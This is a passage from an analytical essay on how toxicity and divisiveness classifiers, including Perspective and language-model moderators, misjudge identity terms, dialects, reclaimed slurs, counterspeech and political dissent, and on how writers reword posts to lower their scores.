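At a threshold of 0.5, the name alone would not trigger a flag. But suppose the comment also contains a mild swear word that is twice as common in hostile comments as in harmless ones. If the classifier treats the two words as independent evidence, the odds of hostility rise from 10:18 to 20:18, a probability of about 53 per cent, and it flags the comment. In a comment without the name, the same swear word would raise the probability only from 10 to about 18 per cent. People who write about the group can therefore swear less than others before the classifier flags them.

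Researchers at Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, found this fault in their own early toxicity models. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that the models gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, so well over half of those containing "gay" were toxic. "Atheist" and "feminist" were no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, so the fault depends on whom people attack on the site the comments come from.

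To correct this, the team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with the whole dataset. They then tested the models on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting different identity terms into templates. Differences in the false positive rate between terms shrank by 29 per cent, while adding the same number of random passages didn't help. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed, with an AUC of 0.959 instead of 0.960. However, most of the differences remained, and the method only helps with terms that developers think to put on the list.

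### Labellers who don't speak the dialect

A list of identity terms does not help with the sentence "I saw his ass yesterday", which contains none. In African American English, "his ass" can simply mean "him", but *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that Perspective gave the sentence a toxicity score of 95 per cent, against 6 per cent for "I saw him yesterday".

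Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using a model based on location and census data. The classifier trained on the first collection wrongly called 46.3 per cent of the non-offensive tweets in African American English offensive, against 9.0 per cent of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. The classifier trained on the second collection wrongly called tweets in the two dialects "abusive" at rates of 26.0 and 4.5 per cent respectively.

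Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. In the first collection it was higher for African American English (94.3 per cent) than for White-aligned English (87.5 per cent). The accuracy and false positive rate for African American English can both be right only if the labellers called nearly nine in ten of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that flagged almost everything would score well. Some of that high share comes from sampling bias, because the collectors searched Twitter using a list of hate speech terms. The false positive rates may even be too low, because they are calculated as if the labellers were always right. A harmless tweet that both the labellers and the classifier misread therefore counts as a correct flag.

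To test the labellers' part in this, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its estimated dialect, and the instructions for a third asked them to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

| What the labellers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
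| the tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| the tweet and its dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| the tweet and the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the drop from 26.9 to 23.2 per cent. The experiment shows that labels depend on what people believe about the writer, which the text alone may not reveal. Because no speakers of the dialect supplied correct answers, it doesn't establish whether the lower figures are more accurate. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

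The pattern extends beyond two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them. Labellers' racist beliefs can contribute to the bias, as can ignorance of the dialect. A review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), describes a 2022 study in which labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Their labels would teach a classifier to flag Black writers and miss attacks on them.

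### Mock insults and reclaimed slurs

Some communities use rude language in a friendly way. LGBTQ people, for example, exchange playful insults partly to cope with hostility from others, a practice researchers call "mock impoliteness". For *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) drew on this research and ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*.

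These scores are partly defensible for a toxicity classifier, which is meant to detect rudeness, because white nationalists can write politely. But anyone who used them to measure divisiveness would wrongly rank joke insults between friends as more divisive than white nationalism, which by definition sets one group against others.

Slang causes similar errors. *SLAyiNG* (2025) presents a collection of queer slang whose examples are all harmless. One hate speech classifier flagged 7.81 per cent of them and another flagged 31.16 per cent. The researchers picked the second because it is good at detecting implicit hate speech, which suggests that making a classifier sensitive to veiled hostility can also make it flag more harmless slang. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, got the highest scores.

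Hiring labellers from the group concerned, a common-sense remedy for annotation bias, does not guarantee that they will agree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had such labellers assess 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. The 21 labellers were Black, LGBTQIA+ or women, depending on the slur. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, which is close to chance.

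These labellers came from networks of AI researchers and had no training for the task, so other labellers might agree with each other more. They also saw the posts without knowing who wrote them or what conversations they came from. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a group has a single view a developer could collect and use as the correct answer. For the n-word and the f-word, Perspective's scores fitted the labellers' decisions better when the labellers imagined an author from outside the group.

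### Gaps between languages

Perspective can score text too high in one language and too low in another. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In another study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A moderator who used one threshold for all three languages would flag too much German text and miss abuse in Hindi. Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training data or how, so outsiders can measure these gaps but can't trace them to a cause.

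### Do language models do better?

Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026, and platforms are turning to large language models that apply a written policy. A model that can process a whole conversation should rely less on single words. Results so far are mixed and vary by group and kind of language.

Errors over identity terms seem to have shrunk in some services. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. In one test, they replaced the name of a minority in a sentence with the name of a dominant group and compared the scores. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people got higher hate scores than their replacements in every service, especially "gay", which scored 0.24 higher on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences were fairly small for terms for women and Black people. Terms for Latinx people often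 scored lower than the word "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

Google's service did much worse on another test. Given 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, it flagged 385 of the 400. Across the five services, neutral statements that named a group and factual descriptions that did so were among the most common false positives. Test data can have the same fault as training data. In one of the collections that Hartmann and colleagues used, 85 per cent of the sentences with neutral terms for minorities were labelled as hate speech.

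There is less sign of progress on dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models annotated Standard American English and African American English, and found gaps in every model. The models rarely mentioned dialect when asked to justify their annotations. The usual check, comparing a small sample of a model's labels with human ones, is therefore unlikely to expose the problem. This matters for the newer classifiers of divisive content because He and colleagues' training labels came from a language model.

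Reclaimed slurs produced the worst results. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave the 300 posts from the earlier study to four general language models and four moderation systems. Agreement with the majority of the community labellers, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, meaning worse than chance, and the best scored 0.04. The moderation system WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

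These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. The labellers barely agreed with one another about the n-word, so a human judge might not match their majority verdict much better. The labellers were also told to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas the models' basic prompt apparently contained only a definition of the task. WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, three of the general models, are well behind the best models of late 2026.

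Better instructions helped some systems, though longer definitions made Llama 3's results worse. When Chance and Chang added a line to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The line lowered the scores ShieldGemma gave to reclaimed posts by 0.13 on average, but it also lowered those of derogatory posts by 0.06. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. That seems slightly harsh, since the scores of reclaimed posts fell about twice as much.

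Another idea is to tell the model who is speaking. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, built a classifier of reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish that used a user's tweet and profile to estimate whether they were LGBTQ+. It did about as well as a standard model without this information. The estimates may have been too rough to help. Even if better estimates helped, a platform would have to guess whether its users are LGBTQ+ to moderate them, and many users would reasonably object.

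### Why equal error rates and calibrated scores conflict

It is natural to want a classifier to wrongly flag the same share of harmless texts from every group. It is also natural to want its scores to be equally calibrated, meaning that among texts with a score of 0.55, for example, the same share is hostile in every group. A classifier generally can't do both if hostility is more common in one group's texts than in another's.

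In real data, toxicity is often more common among comments that mention an identity. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, examined comments posted on news sites through a service called Civil Comments. Of those that mentioned an identity, 14.9 per cent were toxic, compared with 6.8 per cent of the rest. The invented example below rounds these to 15 and 7 per cent. Its classifier gives only two scores, 0.55 and 0.05, both perfectly calibrated, and flags everything above 0.5.

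| | 1,000 comments that name a group | 1,000 other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.55, flagged | 200 (110 hostile) | 40 (22 hostile) |
| Score 0.05, not flagged | 800 (40 hostile) | 960 (48 hostile) |
| Harmless comments flagged | 90 of 850 (10.6%) | 18 of 930 (1.9%) |
| Hostile comments missed | 40 of 150 (27%) | 48 of 70 (69%) |

A score means the same thing in both columns, but the classifier is more than five times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it names a group. More of the comments that name a group are hard to judge, and the classifier flags the harmless ones among these along with the hostile ones.

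The general relationship is

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

where p is the share of texts that are hostile, v is the share of flags that are correct, and t is the share of hostile texts that the classifier catches. If v and t are the same for both groups, the false positive rate has to be higher where p is higher. With 15 and 7 per cent, it has to be 2.3 times as high. The rates can only be equal if flags are less reliable for one group, if the classifier catches less of the hostility in one group, or if it makes no false positives at all. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a more general version of this conflict in 2016.

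Reichert and colleagues' classifiers had false positive rates two to three times as high for comments that mentioned an identity as for other comments. The formula predicts a gap of about this size from the base rates alone, so such a gap doesn't prove that a classifier overreacts to group names. But these classifiers also missed a larger share of toxic comments when they mentioned an identity, and the base rates don't explain that. The classifiers were worse at judging such comments, which better training could improve.

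Reichert and colleagues' attempted fix shows why the gap in false positive rates is a poor target on its own. They retrained the classifiers on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, with and without identity terms. In the simplest model, the false positive rate rose from 3 to 10 per cent for comments with identity terms and from 1 to 6 per cent for those without. The ratio between the two rates fell, but the classifier flagged more harmless comments in both groups.

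The calculation also depends on the labels being correct. This assumption is fairly reasonable for identity terms, since people do name the groups they attack, but much less so for dialect, where a high rate of "offensive" labels may be largely due to labellers' mistakes. A score perfectly calibrated to those labels reproduces the mistakes. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

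### Choosing a threshold

If the scores are well calibrated and the labels sound, one threshold for everyone is defensible, because it treats equally risky texts alike. Separate thresholds could equalise the false positive rates, but the platform would miss more hostile comments. In the example, cutting the rate for comments that name a group from 10.6 to 1.9 per cent would mean flagging only about 36 of the 200 high-scoring ones. The platform would then catch about 20 of the 150 hostile comments that name a group, instead of 110.

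Classifiers' scores are often not calibrated to begin with. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 review of Perspective that Jigsaw normalised the service's scores against a dataset that was half toxic. Researchers often use a threshold of 0.7. Even if 70 per cent of the texts with that score in the balanced dataset were toxic, by Bayes' rule only about 21 per cent would be toxic on a site where a tenth of comments are. A team that adopts a threshold from another study therefore has little idea how many of its flags will be wrong.

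The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged text. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes sites that use Perspective to warn people before they post, to sort comments for human moderators, or to publish low-scoring comments without review. A false positive does little harm if it only triggers a warning that the writer can ignore. Dixon and colleagues point out that the same bias can have opposite effects on different sites. Harmless comments containing "gay" appear sooner than others if moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones straight away, but they are lost if the site deletes everything above the threshold.

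Adjusting the flagging threshold doesn't remove the bias when a system uses the raw score. A feed ranking that subtracts the score slightly lowers every post in a dialect that the classifier scores too high, including posts that would never reach a threshold. A training reward based on the score has the same problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models tend to prefer mainstream English to African American Language.

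### The case against leniency

Moderators might raise the threshold for posts that are in a minority dialect or name a minority in order to reduce false positives, but a more lenient rule for a dialect would give less protection to people who are abused in it. People also write hostile things in minority dialects, often about members of the same community. A Black woman who receives abuse in African American English needs protection as much as anyone else.

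Classifiers already miss a lot of hateful content. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful statements in a collection of mostly implicit hate speech, though its false positive rate was only 1.2 per cent. Dialect can also make misses more likely. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters that block harmful requests to image generators and found that text filters under-detected toxic requests written in dialects of English and other languages. This is the opposite of the error that Sap and colleagues found. A classifier that handles a dialect badly can make both errors, so changing its threshold won't fix the problem.

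The objection is strong against lowering the scores of all posts in a dialect or from a group. It is weaker against adding harmless examples to the training data, recruiting labellers who know the dialect, or testing error rates for each variety separately, which all aim to make the scores more accurate. The examples that Dixon and colleagues added reduced the differences in false positives between identity terms without widening the differences in misses. For reclaimed slurs, where even the people concerned disagree, it would be more honest to record the disagreement and send the post to a human moderator than to force a yes or no.

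## When do they suppress legitimate dissent?

Classifiers risk suppressing legitimate dissent whenever their definition of divisive content relies on features that protest shares with hostility. "Legitimate dissent" here means non-violent criticism of a government, party, institution or social arrangement, whether or not the critic is right. People who object to an injustice usually name the group they think is suffering and the one they blame for it. They are often angry, they distrust whoever is in charge, and some refuse to compromise. A classifier can treat any of these as a sign of divisiveness, even in a text in standard English without insults.

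### Claims of discrimination

To discriminate against people is to treat them worse because of their group. A complaint about discrimination therefore has to mention a group and link a bad outcome to belonging to it. Those are almost exactly the two signals that He and colleagues look for. Compare two invented comments:

> Landlords here reject Black applicants because they are Black.

> Landlords here reject Black applicants because Black people don't pay their rent.

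Both comments mention a group and link the rejections to its identity. Only the second clearly fits the full definition, because it attributes the rejections to what Black people are supposedly like. The first attributes them to what landlords do. The two signals don't capture this difference, so a classifier that has learned them instead of the definition would flag both comments. A labeller might also flag the first as a sweeping claim about landlords.

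He and colleagues published nine comments with human labels, and three of them have the middle label, "potentially divisive". In one, the writer says, "as a black cop in Texas", that most of "us", though not all, lost faith in the Democratic Party after George Floyd, the Black man whose murder by a police officer in 2020 set off mass protests. In another, the writer asks why Black people "always focus on that they're black" and accuses them of segregating themselves. In the third, the writer warns about politicians who offer simplistic solutions.

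The officer's remark expresses ordinary political disaffection. It describes a change of opinion within the writer's own group, allows for exceptions and ties the change to an event. It fits the middle category, which covers comments that associate a group with some behaviour without making identity the main explanation, but so does any report of how a group votes. The same label covers both a hostile generalisation about Black people and a Black person's account of losing faith in a party.

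This matters because the later models had only two labels. If the team relabelled the middle comments as "divisive", those models learned to flag the officer, and if it relabelled them as "not divisive", they learned to pass the generalisation. If the team dropped them, the models had no examples of the cases that most need a careful distinction.

The labellers marked a demand for a judge's removal as non-divisive, so the definition can let blunt criticism of an official pass. He and colleagues also say they prioritised reducing false positives. Testing a few hundred pairs like the two about landlords would show whether they succeeded for complaints of discrimination.

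### Distrust and the refusal to compromise

The AAPA factors have a similar problem. In the coding scheme that Jia and colleagues used, social distrust and opposition to bipartisanship depend on the same two cues: name-calling or "terms that reduce trust", and emotion or exaggeration. A post with both cues gets a 3, the maximum, for each factor. Here is an invented post:

> The water company lied to us for six years about the lead in our pipes, and I'm furious.

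The post mentions no political party, and the writer distrusts one company rather than people in general. But on a literal reading it gets a 3 for both factors, because the word "lied" reduces trust and the writer is plainly emotional.

The scheme for social distance, meaning reluctance to have contact with the other side's supporters, uses three cues: terms that increase insecurity or distrust, emotion, and events that damage communities (its example is a mass shooting). Even more oddly, a parent who writes about being terrified to send a child to school after a shooting meets all three and gets a 3.

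For the X experiment, Piccardi and colleagues used simpler prompts that asked GPT-3.5 a yes-or-no question about each factor. For social distrust and opposition to bipartisanship, the prompts contain only the question and the definition. This is an improvement, because a careful reader would answer "no" to both for the water company post. But opposition to bipartisanship still covers a good deal of principled politics, such as refusing to compromise with the other party over slavery or votes for women.

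Other prompts are broader. The GPT-3.5 prompt for social distance lists terms that increase "hate, prejudice, or discrimination" as a possible sign, which could easily catch a post that complains of discrimination. The prompt for biased evaluation of facts lists discussing a controversial issue "with a certain political stance" as a possible sign, and campaigners do this routinely. These two factors and partisan animosity were the three most common in participants' feeds.

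The prompt on undemocratic practices gives as examples attacks on the independence of the judiciary and challenges to the legitimacy of election results. These examples fit politicians who won't accept defeat, but they also fit an opposition movement in a country where the government rigged the vote. Whether the challenge is justified depends on facts outside the post, and the model had only the post, any text the post quoted and a preview of any linked article.

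A post needed four factors before it moved down the feed, which should protect most mild criticism. A heated complaint can still get there. Suppose that someone writes:

> The Blue government struck thousands of us off the voter roll. Don't trust anyone who defends that, and don't have them at your table.

The post arguably expresses partisan animosity, distrust and social distance, and it takes a side in a factual dispute. Its score would be the same whether or not the government had removed the voters. A defender could fairly reply that telling people to shun their neighbours is divisive even when the grievance is real, but a feed can't demote that message without also demoting the grievance.

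### Quoting hostility to condemn it

Counterspeech answers or condemns hostile speech, often by quoting it, so a classifier has to distinguish mentioning hostile words from using them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this on pairs of a harmful statement and a reply to it. In one pair, the statement is that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces this charge to medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 pairs on hate speech and misinformation, the longest run of words shared by statement and reply averaged 3.4 words.

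These are some of the results for hate speech:

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4.4% | 61.1% |

ToxiGen, an academic classifier of hate speech, flagged 24.4 per cent of the replies but only 22.2 per cent of the hateful statements, so it did no better than chance. Perspective's insult score flags little counterspeech, but mainly because it flags little of anything. GPT-4 did best overall, and current models may well do better. The margins of error are wide, roughly four to ten percentage points either way.

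The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because experts wrote the replies to hate speech. Ordinary people who answer abuse are often rude themselves and don't always use quotation marks. Some of their replies really are divisive, such as one that blames all farmers for a farmer's insult. So a classifier could flag counterspeech at a higher rate in a real feed, and a larger share of those flags could be correct.

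Gligorić and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each text used harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech. Across replies to hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of those where it made this mistake and 4.5 per cent of the others. Prompts that taught the models the distinction reduced the wrongful flags, which is decent evidence that the confusion causes some of them. The difference in flagging rates alone would not show this, because some replies may be hard to classify in every way.

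These results concern hate speech and misinformation, but the classifier in the X experiment faced the same difficulty. When a post quoted another post, the software added the quoted text after the word "Quoting" and sent everything to GPT-3.5. The prompts asked whether messages "express" animosity or support for violence, but included no instructions about quotations. If someone quoted a threat to condemn it, GPT-3.5 therefore had to distinguish that person's words from the quoted ones.

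Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention. If a long post opened by quoting an abusive message the writer had received, Perspective could score the abuse but not the writer's response.

### Posts about encounters with racism

People who describe racism they have experienced face a related problem, because they have to say what somebody did or said to them. In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, on real posts from a neighbourhood-based social media platform. When users described being targets of racism, all five algorithms disproportionately flagged their posts for removal as toxic.

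Human users did the same, which makes the problem harder to fix. A developer might try to correct the classifier by retraining it on the posts that users report, but those reports contain the same bias. Vice's *Nextdoor Knows Its Users Are Racist* reports that volunteer moderators on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network, at one point regularly removed posts that supported the Black Lives Matter protests and disabled or banned some of the accounts behind them. A classifier trained on those decisions would learn that support for the protests breaks the rules.

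In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues found that witnessing this kind of suppression made Black Americans view the community and their place in it more negatively. The harm of a false positive therefore extends beyond the person who wrote the post. They also found that reframing the platform's guidelines reduced silencing by users across the political spectrum, so at least some of the human flagging probably comes from how people understand the rules rather than from settled hostility.

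The algorithms in this study scored toxicity. Compared with them, a classifier of divisive content might give less weight to the slurs reported in such posts but more weight to the posts' subject, which is one group's treatment of another. Only a test on such posts would show which effect is larger.

### Criticism of governments and war

Hostility classifiers often flag criticism of states, which made up about a fifth of the flags in Ferrara's study of government influence campaigns. A citizen who opposes a war could write many of the same sentences, and a classifier that uses only the text cannot distinguish the citizen's posts from the campaign's.

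Which languages classifiers cover can matter as much as how accurate they are. The consultancy BSR, commissioned by Meta, later reviewed the company's moderation during the May 2021 fighting between Israel and Hamas. It reported in 2022 that Meta had removed too much Arabic content relative to Hebrew content. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so enforcement would have been one-sided even if the Arabic classifier had been perfectly accurate.

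Human Rights Watch later collected 1,050 cases from October and November 2023 in which Instagram or Facebook had removed or suppressed posts about the war in Gaza. All but one of the cases involved peaceful support for Palestine. The organisation had asked people to send in cases, so the numbers don't show how often this happened or whether supporters of Israel had fewer complaints. It also isn't clear how many of the decisions a classifier made.

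Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. Perspective's F1 score was at most 0.33 at every threshold. It therefore detected incivility in these tweets poorly, but the low F1 score could reflect missed incivility as well as flags on fair criticism.

### Meta's retreat from politics

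The most reliable way to reduce political hostility in a feed is to show less political content. In February 2021, Meta began showing fewer political posts to a small share of Facebook users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and soon afterwards in the United States. It later extended the policy to other countries. In 2024, it stopped recommending political posts on Instagram and Threads from accounts that users didn't follow, unless they opted in.

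Meta's policy was deliberate topic confounding. On Instagram, Meta counted a post as political if it was likely to mention governments, elections or social topics that affect a group of people or society at large. A post about discrimination meets that definition even if it is written calmly. The 2021 tests also exempted official government agencies, so a ministry's announcement could keep its place in the feed while a citizen's complaint about the ministry moved down.

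Most of what outsiders know about the effects on Facebook comes from a January 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on internal documents. Views fell more for publishers that Facebook considered high quality than for outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and users didn't like the changed feed. Donations through Facebook's charity fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022, though the fall may have had other causes too. Meta abandoned the most drastic version of the plan that summer.

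The evidence on campaigners is thinner. Accountable Tech, an advocacy group critical of Meta, followed five large Instagram accounts that post about politics and social issues and reported in 2024 that their average weekly reach had dropped by about 65 per cent. Five accounts are a tiny sample, and reach varies with the news. A large drop is still plausible, because campaigns depend on reaching people who don't already follow them, and they do that through recommendations.

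Meta reversed the policy in January 2025, calling it "a pretty blunt approach". It said it would bring political content back according to what each user seemed to want.

Meta's policy doesn't show that demoting hostility would do the same harm. A classifier that could distinguish hostility from complaint would not demote most news, charity appeals and campaigns. But one that relied partly on topic would repeat the policy in a weaker form, probably without anyone announcing it.

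### Does justice sometimes need conflict?

Even a classifier that identified conflict accurately would penalise some conflict that a democracy needs. This objection is more basic than the earlier ones about errors.

Martin Luther King Jr. wrote the "Letter from Birmingham Jail" in 1963 to answer white clergymen who had called the city's civil rights protests unwise and untimely. He argued that non-violent protest creates tension on purpose, so that a community has to confront an issue it has refused to negotiate. He criticised white moderates for preferring "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to a peace that includes justice.

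King also wrote that "privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily". It mentions groups and attributes a bad outcome to their position, so it nearly satisfies both of He and colleagues' signals. People content with the status quo can usually defend it calmly or say nothing, so a penalty on tension falls more heavily on those who want change.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young made a related argument in her 2001 essay "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy". It presents a debate between a deliberative democrat, who believes citizens should settle disputes by exchanging reasons, and an activist, who thinks the powerful usually set the terms of such exchanges and would rather picket a meeting than join it. Young thinks democracy needs both and that the tension between them won't go away. On this view, a ranking that rewards reasoned discussion and penalises pickets favours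 the deliberative democrat in a dispute that should stay open.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that politics always involves conflict between an "us" and a "them". In Mouffe's account, democracy's task is to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Mouffe warns that if the main parties hide their real differences behind a consensus, extremists will exploit the conflict instead.

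The strength of these arguments against a classifier depends on how it defines divisive content. King rejected violence and hatred, and Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies is close to what the AAPA factors on violence and undemocratic practices are meant to detect. The arguments are much stronger against penalising opposition to bipartisan cooperation, or against any definition that treats naming an opposing group as divisive in itself.

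Deliberative democrats can reply that contempt silences people too. Nobody flags or demotes a person who gives up on a discussion after a week of abuse, so the loss never appears in an audit. Some research supports this. *Exposure to Online Hateful Content and Users' Engagement* (2024) reports what its title calls a "silencing effect" from an experiment in Romania, which varied how hateful Facebook content about Roma people was and whether the comments beneath it were positive or negative. The experiment concerned people's willingness to counter the content or add to it. *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, a study of racist harassment on Twitter, assumes that such harassment demobilises the minorities it targets. Its own experiment found that white men who used racist slurs used them significantly less after a white man with many followers rebuked them.

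The reply is convincing about contempt for people, especially minorities, but much less so about anger at a government, a company or a policy, which rarely drives anyone out of public life. It justifies penalising contempt, not conflict, and so depends on a classifier that can distinguish the two. The results on counterspeech and testimony are a good reason to doubt that today's classifiers do this reliably.

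### The case that demotion does little harm

Downranking removes nothing, as supporters of feed ranking often point out. This is an advantage over deletion, because the writer's followers can still look up a wrongly demoted post and others can link to it. But downranking is still a form of moderation, and a familiar one. Gillespie's *Do Not Recommend* (2022) describes how many platforms already reduce the visibility of content that comes close to breaking their rules. When a post announcing a protest is wrongly demoted, it may not reach enough people before the protest takes place.

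Supporters can also point out that the effect of the X experiment did not differ significantly by party. This is only moderate evidence that readers in both parties responded alike, because the 425 Republicans were spread over four groups and the study was designed to detect the overall effect. It also doesn't show whether the classifier treats writers on both sides equally. Before the reranking began, 34 per cent of political posts in Republicans' feeds counted as AAPA, compared with 29 per cent in Democrats' feeds. The feeds alone can't show whether Republicans saw more hostility or the classifier scored their usual subjects and phrases too high.

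The first experiment by Jia and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on free speech. In it, 1,178 American partisans each read one version of a feed of 60 political posts, then rated four statements from 1 to 7, such as that the platform had threatened users' freedom to express themselves or had tried to manipulate them. Moving posts with high AAPA scores to the bottom of the feed didn't raise the perceived threat to free speech, but blurring them behind a content warning did. Perceived threat was 0.57 to 0.77 standard deviations higher with the warnings than with any other feed, which is a large difference.

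Jia and colleagues conclude that downranking avoids the free-speech concerns that warnings provoke. But another of their feeds removed the high-scoring posts and replaced them with pro-democratic ones, and this didn't raise the perceived threat to free speech either. Participants could see a warning but had no way of knowing that a post was missing. The questions therefore measured whether people noticed an intervention. Because the answers didn't register even outright removal, they can't show that downranking is harmless. The X experiment has the same limitation, since 74 per cent of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension.

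All of this evidence comes from readers. Jia and colleagues used old Facebook posts, and the writers in the X experiment kept almost all of their audience. Neither experiment could therefore show whether people whose posts are repeatedly demoted lose followers, tone down their criticism or stop posting, or whether this happens more often to those with a genuine grievance. To find out, a platform would have to randomise writers instead of readers, demote one group's flagged posts for everybody, and follow both groups for months. Writers would need to consent, and those whom demotion would harm most would have the strongest reason to refuse.

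## How do writers and publishers adapt to the score?

Writers change a text when they would rather change it than have it flagged, and the easiest change is often to reword it without making it less hostile. No large platform appears to have ranked everyone's posts by a divisiveness score, so nobody has observed writers adapting to one. The evidence comes from toxicity classifiers, moderation on TikTok and a Facebook ranking that rewarded comments and shares.

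### When rewording pays

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name of strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) every input. A player called Contestant can then change an input x into another one, y, at a cost c(x, y), and tries to make this as large as possible:

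f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 when an input's classification changes from −1 to +1, so Contestant changes a rejected input only if the penalty for reaching some accepted version is less than 2. Hardt and colleagues give the example of school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can fill the attic with unread ones.

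People who reword a post to avoid a flag keep readers they would otherwise lose. But they have to find out what the classifier penalises and spend time rewording, and they may lose other readers if the message gets weaker or harder to follow. A politician with a million followers has a lot to gain and a staff to do the work, and so is more likely to adapt than someone who posts twice a month to forty friends and may never learn that a classifier exists.

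A platform can allow for this in advance by setting a stricter threshold. The invented post about the water tax scored 0.7 with the sneer at city people and 0.6 without it, so a threshold of 0.65 separated the two versions. If any writer can easily lower a score by 0.1, the hostile version drops to 0.6 and passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 catches it again, but the farmer who only complained about the tax now has to reword the complaint as well. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) is about this burden on people who did nothing wrong.

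Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using assumptions about how much each change would burden a spammer. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. The method suits spam because some changes defeat the spammer's purpose, such as removing the link to the malware. Divisive posts rarely have such an essential part, because a writer can express the same contempt in entirely different words.

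Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust alternative. Details of the classifier leak, and outsiders can often work out its rules by watching what gets through.

### Less hostile, or only lower-scoring?

Adaptation isn't always bad. Suppose the author of the water-tax post wants a lower score and considers two replacements for the sentence about city people:

> Most people in the city voted for it, and I don't think they know what it costs us.

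> Some of us are up at five every morning. Others have pools to fill, and they vote accordingly.

Both might score 0.4, but only the first is a real improvement, because it explains the vote by what people know. The second repeats the original accusation in politer words.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines a change as improvement if it alters a cause of the outcome people care about, and as gaming if it alters only something correlated with the outcome. The paper proves that anyone who designs a classifier to encourage improvement has to solve a causal problem. For divisive content, that means knowing which features of a post turn readers against each other. The X experiment showed that posts with high AAPA scores have this effect as a group, but it couldn't show which of the eight factors was responsible, let alone which wording.

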